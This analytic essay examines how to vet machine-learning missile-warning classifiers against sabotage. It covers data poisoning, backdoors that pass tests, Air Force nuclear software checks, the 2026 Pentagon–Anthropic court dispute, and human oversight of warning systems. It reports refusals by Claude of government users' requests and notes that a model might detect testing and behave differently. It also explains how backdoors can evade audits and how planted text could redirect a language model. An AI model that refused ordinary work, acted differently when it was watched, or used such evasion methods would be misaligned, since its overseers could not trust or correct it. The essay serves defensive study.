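Certified defences against poisoning use votes in a different way. In one common design, engineers divide the archive into separate parts by a rule that the attacker cannot influence, such as the recording's serial number. They train one model on each part and take the majority answer. Since each recording goes to only one model, changing it can change at most one vote. If the winning label gets *n*₁ votes and the other gets *n*₂, an attacker has to corrupt at least

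(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

recordings to change the result.

With 101 models, a track might get 90 votes for "launch" and 11 for "false". Corrupting 39 recordings could change at most 39 votes, so "launch" would still win by at least 51 to 50. This holds even if nobody finds the poisoned recordings or knows what the attacker wanted.

This defence leaves each model with much less data to learn from. Dividing 3,000 launches among 101 models gives each about 30. To withstand 250 corrupted recordings, the agency would need at least 501 models that all agreed, and each would learn from only about six launches. A new missile with 20 recorded flights could appear in the training data of at most 20 of the 101 models, so at least 81 would have to recognise it from its resemblance to older missiles. The defence works best with plentiful data, which early warning has for fires and clouds but not for launches.

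The guarantee also depends on how many recordings are corrupted, rather than how many sources. If one simulator supplied artificial attacks to all 101 models, or if they all contained the same pretrained component, a saboteur could corrupt every model by altering that simulator or component. The agency could instead divide the data by source, using three simulators from independent teams, so that a majority vote would withstand the corruption of any one, but this would be expensive.

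### How much a reliability test can absorb

An ordinary test can easily catch indiscriminate poisoning. If poisoning raised the miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a test on 3,000 launches would show about 30 misses instead of three. The test needs trustworthy labels, so a separate agency should keep the test tracks and confirm them against radar or public launch records.

Targeted poisoning is easier to catch than the rule of three might suggest, as long as the testers have examples of the target. Proving that a classifier rarely misses a new missile would take thousands of flights, but a few are enough to reveal that it always misses that missile. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would miss all five of five test flights only once in 10 billion tries, so five misses would be overwhelming evidence that something was wrong, and the testers could refuse the certificate whatever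 the cause. Testing doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses a missile or a trigger that the testers don't have. To guard against that, the agency has to limit how much any one source can influence the model and control who can change the archive.

Testing and certification can together cover adversarial inputs within any range of changes that engineers can describe in the classifier's own measurements. The engineers would then have to ask missile specialists whether an enemy could go beyond that range. Decoys and jamming are a different problem because they make the measurements themselves false. If a classifier labels a perfect decoy as a missile, its reliability test would not count that as an error, and a better classifier would give the same answer from the same signal.

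## Whether sabotage checks on nuclear software and its makers carry over to learned models

The US Air Force looks for sabotage in the software that arms a nuclear bomb or releases it from an aircraft, even though that software has no more goals than a launch classifier does. It does so under manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reported in June 2025 that staff were rewriting the manual, with publication expected that year. The Air Force has not changed the public text since August 2022.

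### Accidental and deliberate faults

The Air Force uses two main kinds of independent evaluation. In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), evaluators check that software meets the nuclear safety requirements and assume any fault is accidental. In an NSCCA, they also look for faults that someone introduced on purpose.

| | NSATE | NSCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about faults | Accidental | Possibly deliberate |
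| What evaluators try to show | The software does what the safety requirements call for | It does that, and nothing else that could breach nuclear safety |
| Source of the tests | Evaluators may reuse the developer's tests | Evaluators write their own, aimed at finding sabotage |
| Protection of the evaluation itself | Normal industry security | Special measures against sabotage, and a record of changes that nobody can forge or deny |

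Many of the safeguards against a dishonest developer of nuclear software also apply to learned models. The evaluators must have their own managers, budget and technical staff, and cannot belong to the same company or government organisation as the developer. A developer must wait three years, or the length of the last release cycle if that is longer, before hiring a former evaluator for the same programme. The wait makes it harder for the developer to learn about the tests by hiring an evaluator, or to reward a lenient one with a job.

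Evaluators also keep their methods secret. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and even their fault reports should not reveal which procedure found the fault. If a fault looks deliberate, they must report it directly to the Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch. Otherwise, the only office to hear of it might be the programme office, which chose the developer and has a schedule to keep.

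At the end, the evaluators should compile the source code again and compare the result bit for bit with the software the developer delivered. Any difference means that the delivered program did not come from the source code they examined. They get their own copies of the compiler and other tools from the original vendors, so the developer cannot give them tampered versions.

The developer must buy its compilers in a way that prevents anyone from planting malicious code in them. One accepted method is a blind purchase, in which the seller does not know that the tool is for a nuclear weapon system. This partly protects against a compiler like Thompson's, because a seller who cannot identify the customer cannot prepare a special copy for it. But if somebody had tampered with the compiler for every customer, the developer and the evaluators would get the same tampered result.

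### Which software the rules cover

People who favour reliability certification can point out that few programs undergo NSCCA. With a few exceptions, the Department of the Air Force requires it only if software can start, alter or validate a critical signal, or shares memory with software that can. A critical signal is a message or action that helps ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again, such as a command to arm or launch it. A component that passes on an encrypted signal but cannot read or usefully change it does not need NSCCA. Navigation equipment usually needs only NSATE.

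The manual also applies only to weapon systems. It covers software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching, releasing, authorising or monitoring the use of a nuclear weapon, or for making one safe. It does not mention missile warning. The four surety standards behind it concern accidental explosions, deliberate and inadvertent misuse of weapons, and physical security, not false warnings.

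This boundary exists because, in the Air Force's scheme, nearly every critical signal begins with "human intent", meaning an authorised person's action. Software for planning aircraft missions does not need this certification because a person later enters the target into the weapon system. A launch classifier works even earlier, before several officers and a president make their decisions.

But the boundary protects against software that bypasses a human decision, and a saboteur who caused a false warning would not need to bypass anyone. The president would make the decision based on that warning, and every certified program after that would carry out the order correctly. If the saboteur hid an attack instead, the president might never make a decision for the software to carry out.

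Two of the manual's finer distinctions suggest how the Air Force might treat warning software if it extended the rules:

- Security software for a weapon needs only NSATE if a person also takes part, but NSCCA if the software is solely responsible. A classifier that ranks tracks for a crew would then get the lighter check, and one that discards tracks unseen would get the stricter one.
- Two independent navigation sources that rely on different physical effects may not need even NSATE, but the software that combines them into one position would most likely need NSCCA. In early warning, the strictest check would then fall on sensor fusion.

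Some broader rules do cover warning systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about the AI company Anthropic, describes a law that allows the Pentagon to exclude suppliers who might sabotage national security systems. These include systems for intelligence and for command and control of the forces, so a warning centre's computers should qualify. The Pentagon also issued an instruction in 2012 on protecting its most critical systems from sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. These rules help officials keep out suspect suppliers, but no public rule appears to require an independent team to check warning software for sabotage, although a secret one may exist.

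### Applying the requirements to a trained network

If the Air Force put a launch classifier through NSCCA anyway, the developer could not exempt the weights by arguing that they are only data, because the Department of the Air Force counts external parameters and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates. A small neural network would easily meet some of the requirements but would not meet others at all.

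| Requirement | Could a small network meet it? |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with secret tests | Yes |
| Protection against tampering on the way to the user | Yes, with signed weights |
| No code that modifies itself | Yes, if the weights stay fixed after training |
| Unforgeable record of changes | Yes, if it also covers the training data |
| Bit-for-bit rebuild | Yes, if the training is repeatable |
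| Review of outside software | Partly |
| No unused code | Only in a sense that tells the evaluators very little |
| Each safety requirement traceable to a unit of code | No |
| Source code that an auditor can read | No |
| Evidence that it does nothing unintended | Not against a skilled builder |

A developer can sign a model's weights like any other file, by running the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint and signing the fingerprint with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The warning computer recalculates the fingerprint when it starts and does not run the model unless the result matches the signed one. The signature proves that the crew has the model the developer signed, but a dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model.

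A rebuild reveals more but takes more preparation. Evaluators need the source code and the compiler to rebuild ordinary software, but to rebuild a network they need the archive of tracks, the training code, the exact versions of its libraries, the starting random numbers and the order in which the model saw the examples. Even then, two runs may differ, because computers round their results and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow over many training steps. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows the training but should be practical for a small classifier.

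If the rebuilt weights match, the builder cannot have altered them after training or used different code from the code the evaluators read. A match does not rule out poisoned tracks or rigged random numbers, because the rebuild would reproduce their effects. The evaluators should therefore supply the random numbers themselves and treat the archive as part of the source code.

Auditing an archive is slow. If it held 3,000 launches and 3.6 million false tracks, as in the earlier example, an analyst would need 500 hours to spend ten minutes on each launch, and 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to spend ten seconds on each false track. Provenance records can shorten the audit. If they show which satellite recorded each track, who labelled it and who later changed the label, the evaluators can start with the changed labels and with any person or source whose labels are often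 wrong.

Keeping tests secret matters even more for a learned model than for ordinary code. A developer who learned which tracks the model got wrong could add them to the training data, and the model would pass next time without having become much better at recognising similar tracks. Even if the evaluators reveal only whether a model passed, a developer who can keep submitting versions may eventually pass by luck. Suppose every version of a classifier misses 1 launch in 100, and the evaluators pass any version that recognises all 300 launches in their test. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developer submits 20 versions whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. The evaluators need to limit the number of attempts or use fresh launches each time, which is difficult because launches are scarce.

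A neural network can satisfy the rule against unused code without giving the assurance that the rule was meant to provide. The Air Force prefers evaluators to check for unused code by running tests and recording which statements in the program never execute. In ordinary software this is a good way to find a hidden function, because an instruction such as "if the password is X, let the user in" doesn't run until someone types X. But a simple neural network applies the same multiplications and additions to every track, so one test track executes all the code, and a backdoor has no separate statement that would show up as unused. Evaluators could look instead for artificial neurons that stay inactive throughout the tests, like those that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign networks, but a skilled builder might not leave any.

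The Air Force forbids developers to use open-source or commercial software unless they have fully reviewed its source code, with an exception for some operating systems. Machine-learning libraries are far too large for a full review to be practical. But after training, engineers can rewrite a small network as a short program that evaluators can read, in C, one of three languages the manual recommends. The training library would then play the role of a compiler, which developers must buy safely but the Air Force does not certify. A pretrained component is harder to accept because it adds more weights and has no source code to review.

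### How much of a network anyone can explain

The most serious failure in the table is that an auditor cannot read the rules a network has learned. The Department of the Air Force wants all source code to be intelligible and easy to audit, even when another program generated it. It also wants developers to trace every safety requirement to a single function or procedure. The program that runs a network is readable, but it consists of multiplying and adding, and the weights determine which tracks it accepts.

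Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity means. They can explain parts of what some networks do, but they cannot yet fully explain a large network. A partial explanation might help evaluators notice something suspicious, but it could not replace readable source code, which the Air Force tells evaluators to examine directly.

A launch classifier could be much smaller than a modern language model, so it may be possible to explain even though large networks are difficult to explain. The buyer can also avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. A linear classifier with 36 measurements has 36 weights and a constant, which fit on one page. A missile specialist could ask why high speed counts towards "launch" and why a certain direction of flight counts against it. Somebody would have to explain any odd weight, though the explanation might be innocent.

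The simpler model may make more mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a network misses 1 launch in 1,000 and a readable model misses 3. Suppose also that the chance of hidden sabotage is 1 in 100 for the network but 1 in 1,000 for the readable model, because auditors would probably notice sabotage in a model they can read. The network then has about a 1.1 per cent chance of missing a given missile in a surprise attack, and the readable model about 0.4 per cent. If sabotage were a hundred times less likely in both cases, the figures would be about 0.11 and 0.3 per cent, and the network would be the better choice.

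The Air Force allows deviations from its requirements, so an official could approve a network and demand other safeguards in return, but that approval might last only until the network is retrained. The Air Force may accept lighter retesting when an update does not change the critical code. Retraining, however, changes nearly all of a network's weights, so evaluators would have no unchanged part to skip. Northrop Grumman plans to add new foreign weapons to its training scenarios as they appear. Evaluators would have to repeat the full check each time, or crews would be left with a certified model that was not trained on the newest missiles.

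### Software that cannot fail safe

Weapon software can usually respond to a fault by doing nothing. The Department of the Air Force regards a launch command that fails to get through as a loss of reliability but generally not as a safety problem. Software that detects an unauthorised change to its own code must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state. The main exception to doing nothing is a command to make a weapon safe, which has to get through.

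Designers can put a small device between the main computer and the weapon to monitor for regular "keep alive" messages. If the messages stop, the device switches off whatever the computer had activated. Evaluators can check such a simple device thoroughly, which leaves them less to prove about the complicated main computer.

A warning classifier has no equivalent safe default. If it stops, the crew may assume there is no launch, which is what a country striking first would want. If it labels every track a launch, the real ones become hard to find. Perhaps the least bad default is to send every track to the crew without a label. If the classifier had been removing 80 per cent of false tracks, the crew would then have to check five times as many, 1,200 per launch instead of 240. An attacker who could make the classifier fail on cue could impose this extra work during an attack, although the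 missiles would still be on the screen.

A small monitoring program could still check the signature on the weights and alert the crew if the classifier had stopped. It could not check whether the classifier was right without recognising missiles itself. This supports the case for reliability certification. Weapon software can be safe even if it often fails to work, so evaluators can concentrate on what it must never do, but a warning classifier is safe only if it is accurate. Its error rates therefore deserve more attention than those of most weapon software, whatever else the evaluators check.

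### Clearances and two-person control

Since evaluators cannot read a network, vetting the people who made it matters more. The obvious candidates are the engineers who write the training code, the staff who label tracks, the developers who build the attack simulator and the administrators who run the training computers. Many of them have the combination of access and technical knowledge that brings the strictest checks under the Personnel Reliability Program.

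Checks on a system's makers usually start with security clearances, which companies need as well as people. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. But a clearance covers a person or company only at the time of the investigation, so it does not show what anyone later did to a model.

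Nuclear organisations use two-person control to keep a cleared person from tampering with a weapon alone. It requires a second qualified person who can recognise an incorrect act. For a classifier, it would require two people to approve every change to the archive, the training code and the simulator, to start a training run, and to sign the weights.

Suppose 50 people can alter the model's training and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for an enemy. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9 per cent. If a second person must approve every change, so that sabotage needs two such people, the chance falls to about 0.12 per cent. If an honest reviewer misses a malicious change one time in ten, it rises to about 0.6 per cent. These figures assume that recruitments are independent, but an intelligence service that had recruited one engineer and knew about the rule would start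 looking for a second.

The reviewer also has to understand the change, and a second engineer who can follow ten new lines of training code will learn little from reading ten thousand altered weights. Two-person control should therefore apply to everything that goes into training. A computer should then carry out the training, and a rebuild from the same inputs should confirm that nobody interfered.

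Commercial suppliers are harder to supervise. An agency can buy chips and download public libraries without revealing what they are for, which makes it difficult for anyone to target the warning system through them. But the agency cannot hide the purpose from a contractor who needs the archive of missile tracks. The contractor's staff could work on government computers under clearances and two-person control, unlike the many volunteers who contribute to open-source libraries.

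### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, judges in two American courts had to decide whether officials could exclude a commercial supplier's model because of what the supplier might do to it, without showing that the model worked badly. The supplier was Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of large language models. The dispute was not about missile warning, and Claude is not a narrow classifier.

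The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its case was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough.

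On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

The Pentagon argued in its memorandum that AI models were easy to manipulate and that it would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. It also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government gave up that part of its case and then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version.

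The two courts read different laws and reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest action it names | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

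In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that openly refusing a contract term was not one. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust Anthropic, partly because of its statements to the press, and Lin found that they had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She noted that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each model before using it, and that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would miss a hidden bias.

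The government could have answered that last point by noting that a skilled builder can hide a backdoor from tests. But that concern applies to every company that supplies a large model, so it is a much better argument for stricter checks on all of them than for excluding only Anthropic.

The September ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), was decided 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The Pentagon was therefore unsure that Claude would perform when needed. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that how a supplier changes a product's function matters, whatever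 the reason for the change.

The evidence for that uncertainty is open to dispute. Lin had found that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it. The company's limits on military use were purely contractual, and the models the Pentagon had contained no technical means of enforcing them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court majority focused instead on what could happen in the future, and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

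Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant only deceptive or subversive manipulation. The National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could cover any company that sends out software updates or could cut off a customer for not paying. By contrast, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon in court. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

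The appeals ruling may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. No later ruling had appeared by early December.

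If the September reading survives, officials could exclude a classifier's supplier simply because it was able to change how the classifier behaved. That is close to what advocates of wider vetting want, since officials would not have to prove a motive. But every supplier of a trained model has that ability, and having it is not evidence of misuse, so the ruling does not help officials decide which suppliers to distrust.

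An official certifying a nuclear component may need neither law. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and the official could decline to approve a classifier without accusing anyone of sabotage. Punishing a supplier for restrictions it has disclosed could also make evaluation harder. Evaluators depend on developers for honest records of data, training and known weaknesses, and a company that expects to lose the contract for being candid has a reason to say less.

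### Replacing the classifier with a general-purpose model

The Pentagon may eventually want a general-purpose model to do a launch classifier's work, because the model could also read intelligence reports and explain its conclusions. Several assumptions that made the narrow classifier easy to vet would then no longer hold.

The claim that the software has no goals changes most for a general-purpose model, because its makers deliberately give it dispositions. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and Amodei describes the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality". Whether or not these are really goals, the model may decline a task for reasons its makers trained into it, and it sometimes behaves in ways they did not intend. An official could not use a narrow classifier's lack of goals as a reason to skip asking how a general-purpose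 model is disposed to act.

A refusal would also be more serious in a warning centre. When the commercial version of Claude refused health officials' prompts, they could wait while Anthropic fixed the problem. A model that refused to assess a missile track because the request resembled something dangerous could miss a launch. Engineers could prevent outright refusals by forcing the model to answer either "launch" or "false track", but the training that made it refuse would still influence which answer it gave.

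A warning agency could retrain a small classifier overnight, but retraining a leading language model would be impractical because it would take enormous computing power and all of the developer's data. Much of that data comes from the open internet, which outsiders can poison far more easily than a closed archive.

A general-purpose language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so an enemy might also be able to manipulate it by planting an instruction in a report it reads. A narrow classifier does not have this weakness, because it takes in only a fixed list of measurements. The language model might also detect from the text that it is being tested, in which case good behaviour in the test would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

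The Pentagon's existing checks on Claude, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them, are closer to NSATE than to NSCCA. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies run security tests and test each new model on prompts that resemble real work, comparing its answers with those of people and a baseline. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation, so the evaluation has the independence the Air Force requires. But nothing in the description suggests that the evaluators rebuild the model or search for a fault its maker deliberately put there.

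Evaluators would also struggle to say what such a search should rule out in a general-purpose model. NSCCA is meant to show that software performs its authorised functions and nothing else. A launch classifier is authorised only to output one of two labels. But a general-purpose model is useful because nobody has to list its functions in advance, so an agency applying the Air Force's rule would first have to remove most of the capabilities it had paid for.

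## Whether independent sensors and human judgement contain a compromised classifier

A nuclear organisation could spend much less on checking a launch classifier for sabotage if the rest of the warning system reliably caught the classifier's mistakes. In November 1979, after false data had put more than 200 Soviet missiles on NORAD's display, Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that the warning system corrects errors before they can spread dangerously (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). If that holds for every kind of error, a backdoor in one classifier is just another fault for the system to correct, and an official has little reason to investigate who built it.

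### What a second kind of sensor adds

Hart and Goldwater described dual phenomenology, the pairing of heat-sensing satellites with radars, as a critical feature of American warning. The pairing helps because few things cause a false alarm in both sensors. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a plume to a satellite, but a radar pointed the same way finds no missile. On 3 October 1979 a radar reported a false launch after picking up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

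But confirmation takes time. In 1980 the satellites were supposed to detect a launch almost at once, coastal radars to pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars to find intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. Until the radars could detect the missiles, officers had only the satellites' evidence. If that evidence looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts compared their data, and NORAD's commander decided whether to dismiss the threat.

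How much the second sensor helps depends on how the officers combine the two. Suppose that the satellites and the radars each miss 1 launch in 1,000 and each mistake 1 harmless event in 1,000 for a launch, all independently:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Launches missed | Harmless events that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report a launch | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either sensor is enough | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

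Requiring both satellites and radars to detect missiles before raising an alarm gives excellent protection against a classifier that reports nonexistent missiles. It gives no protection against one that suppresses warnings of real missiles, because a saboteur can prevent the alarm by blocking the satellite detections alone. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the radars can still detect the missiles, though several minutes later than the satellites would have.

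Officers can require more confirmation for some decisions than for others. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines on an unconfirmed warning. Hart and Goldwater thought this was prudent because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape. But a president considering retaliation should want both sensors to agree.

### When both sensors fail for the same reason

The figure of 1 in 1,000,000 comes from multiplying 1 in 1,000 by itself, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the chance that each channel fails, a channel being a sensor together with the software that interprets it. Let β be the share of those failures whose cause affects both channels. The chance that both fail is then

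β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, even a small β removes most of the benefit:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |

When β, the share of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause, is 10 per cent, adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly changes the chance of a joint failure, because whatever disables the first two disables the third as well. Making two channels ten times more reliable makes a joint failure only ten times rarer, whereas it would be a hundred times rarer if the channels failed independently.

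A reliability certificate for each classifier would give *p* but not β, which depends on what the two classifiers have in common. Testing is a poor way to measure β. By the rule of three, showing that both channels miss the same launch less than once in a million would take 3 million launches that both had a chance to detect, so the official has to look for shared causes directly.

### What learned components might share

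However different the sensors are, the software that interprets their data may have a common origin.

| Shared part | How it could affect both channels | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One dishonest engineer alters both classifiers | Use different companies and staff |
| Pretrained model | Both classifiers inherit the same backdoor or blind spot | Train at least one from scratch |
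| Training labels | A launch that the radars missed becomes a "false track" in the satellite archive too | Confirm labels from a third source |
| Simulator | Both classifiers learn the same mistaken picture of an attack | Commission independent simulators |
| Fusion software | It discards tracks that both classifiers labelled correctly | Let officers see each sensor's data directly |

Checking the satellite archive's labels against radar records is a good defence against poisoned data, but it also trains the satellite classifier on the radars' mistakes. Public launch announcements can help check the labels, except for launches that a rival keeps secret.

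Sharing models can also make people's judgements less independent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that it removes the differences in thinking that help people notice what a shared model has missed. Two command posts that use the same software to interpret a warning may agree without either having checked it.

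A saboteur can target the parts that both channels share, whereas accidents affect those parts only some of the time. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has sabotaged the fusion software to hide an attack, there is the same chance that the software hides the attack from both channels, however good the sensors are. If the saboteur instead had to compromise two separately built classifiers, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance of compromising both would be 1 in 10,000. The real chance would probably be higher because the two attempts would not be independent, but the saboteur would still need two sets of accomplices and run a greater risk of discovery.

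The Space Force's plan to feed radar data into FORGE, its new ground system for satellite warning, could create a shared component of this kind. The fusion software that the Defense Innovation Unit is seeking could also create one. Agahi suggests using AI to recognise when a faulty sensor has caused a warning. This check would be independent only if the monitoring model came from a different supplier than the classifier and was trained on different data.

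### The false attack of 9 November 1979

The alarm that prompted Brown's report began when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass attack, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard.

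According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed nothing to match the launches on NORAD's display, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles supposedly on their way. The conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared.

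The officers could make this comparison because, as Hart and Goldwater explain, the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts, as well as through NORAD's computers. This arrangement also exposed the false warnings of June 1980, which reached the other command posts only through NORAD.

Brown's account is the best official evidence that containment works, but he was responsible for the system and was advising Carter on how to reassure Congress, the press and allies. The National Security Archive quotes a less reassuring account from a memoir by Robert Gates, who was then on the White House staff. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The story is second-hand and dates from 1996, but if it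 is right, the alarm reached the White House before the officers' doubts did.

According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the data passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. The Archive therefore calls it a distortion to say, as many accounts do, that someone loaded the wrong training tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

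NORAD made a repetition much less likely, without needing to know the cause, by moving software testing to a separate centre so that test data would no longer pass through the live system. The GAO says the separate centre cost $16 million. This is a strong argument for containment, because closing a route for false data works whether the data came from a mistake or a saboteur.

### Would a fusion system have believed it?

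In Brown's account, the officers rejected the 1979 warning largely because of sensor data that reached them by a route the simulation had not entered. This suggests that the alarm could be recognised as false without looking beyond the sensor data, contrary to the assumption behind Lin's view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a fusion system would almost certainly have believed it. A fusion system connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had the same contradictory evidence, but one that took its data only from NORAD's warning computers would have received a report of 200 missiles and no evidence against it. Even with direct connections, the system might have given the contradiction too little weight unless its engineers had trained it on cases where the sources disagreed.

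Lin's argument is much stronger if the false data enters every sensor feed before the routes divide. A saboteur who inserted matching satellite and radar tracks would leave no contradiction for officers or software to find. Only other information, such as the state of relations with the supposed attacker, could then expose the attack as false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that low tension between the superpowers made some people sceptical of the 1979 warning from the start. But in a crisis, the same reasoning would make a false warning more believable.

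The 1979 alarm is also poor evidence that the system would expose a hidden attack. The officers saw a screen full of missiles, which gave them a strong reason to look for contrary evidence. If a classifier at the satellites' ground station rejected real missiles, even the direct feeds might omit them. All four command posts would then agree that there was no attack, and nobody would call a conference until a radar detected the missiles.

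The officers recognised the false data in June 1980, but some confusion followed, and Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began during that confusion. An attacker might therefore use a false alarm to distract a crew, even if the crew recognised it as false.

### Will the crew overrule the software?

People can independently check the software only if they are willing to disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves, can make a crew act on a wrong recommendation. It can also make them do nothing because the software raised no alert, which is what an attacker trying to hide missiles would want.

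The best recent experiments do not show that military participants simply obey the software. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets from the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 demographically similar members of the public from nine countries. Each participant tried to identify a target in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

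This is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, not watching a screen at the end of a night shift. They were also volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026; cited in Bruce Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026), found a bias in the opposite direction. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real AI system for choosing targets. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, they distrusted it less and considered the recommendations more carefully.

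Distrust of the classifier would help a warning crew reject a false alarm but could also make it doubt a real attack. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Neither experiment reproduced the conditions that would most favour a backdoor. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A backdoored classifier could perform almost perfectly for years, so the crew might have stopped checking it by the time the trigger appeared.

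People can also pass on an AI's mistakes under their own names. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of false intelligence that an analyst had produced with AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. It is unclear how the analyst used the AI, but the officers planning the operation were relying on what looked like a human assessment.

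A crew can check a classifier more independently by reviewing a random sample of the tracks it rejects. If the classifier rejects 960 of the 1,200 false tracks per launch, as in the earlier example, a 5 per cent sample would add 48 tracks to the 240 that the crew already sees, about a fifth more work. If the classifier also rejected a single missile, the sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of including it, but if it rejected 100, the chance of including at least one would be over 99 per cent. Even if the crew recognised only half of the missiles in the sample, it would have a 92 per cent chance of spotting at least one of the 100.

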